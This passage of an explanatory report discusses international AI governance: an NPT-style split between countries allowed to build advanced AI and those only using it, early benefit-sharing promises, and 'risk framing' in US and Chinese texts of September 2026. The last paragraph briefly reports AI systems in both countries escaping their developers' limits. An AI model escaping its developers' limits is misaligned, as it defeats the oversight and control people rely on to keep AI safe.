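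Countries outside the leading group may reject the terms. NPT+ would divide the world into those allowed to build the most advanced AI and those who could only use it, and India's long refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how some of them might react. The division would be harder to defend than the nuclear one if countries needed the same chips for ordinary economic growth. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want rich countries to promise a share of AI's benefits before anyone knows how large the benefits will be, when such promises are easier to obtain. They also want to widen access to AI, noting that only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. But a government gives up little by making a promise that early, and might break it after learning how much it would have to pay.

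Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who developed the case for positive linkage, prefer risk framing to relying on threats. Risk framing, they argue, acknowledges serious dangers without keeping countries in a permanent state of emergency, which they think suits international agreements better. They admit that it may also lead people to accept insecurity as normal and begin to police their own behaviour. It also depends on trust between rivals, which they say governments would have to build.

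The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 fit their preference for risk framing. Both refer to "risks and benefits" and to incidents, and neither passage names an enemy or mentions human survival. This is weak evidence that risk framing produced the agreement, because diplomats tend to choose mild language whatever their governments fear. The leaders also met only weeks after AI systems in both countries had escaped their developers' limits, so they may have been more worried than the wording suggests.
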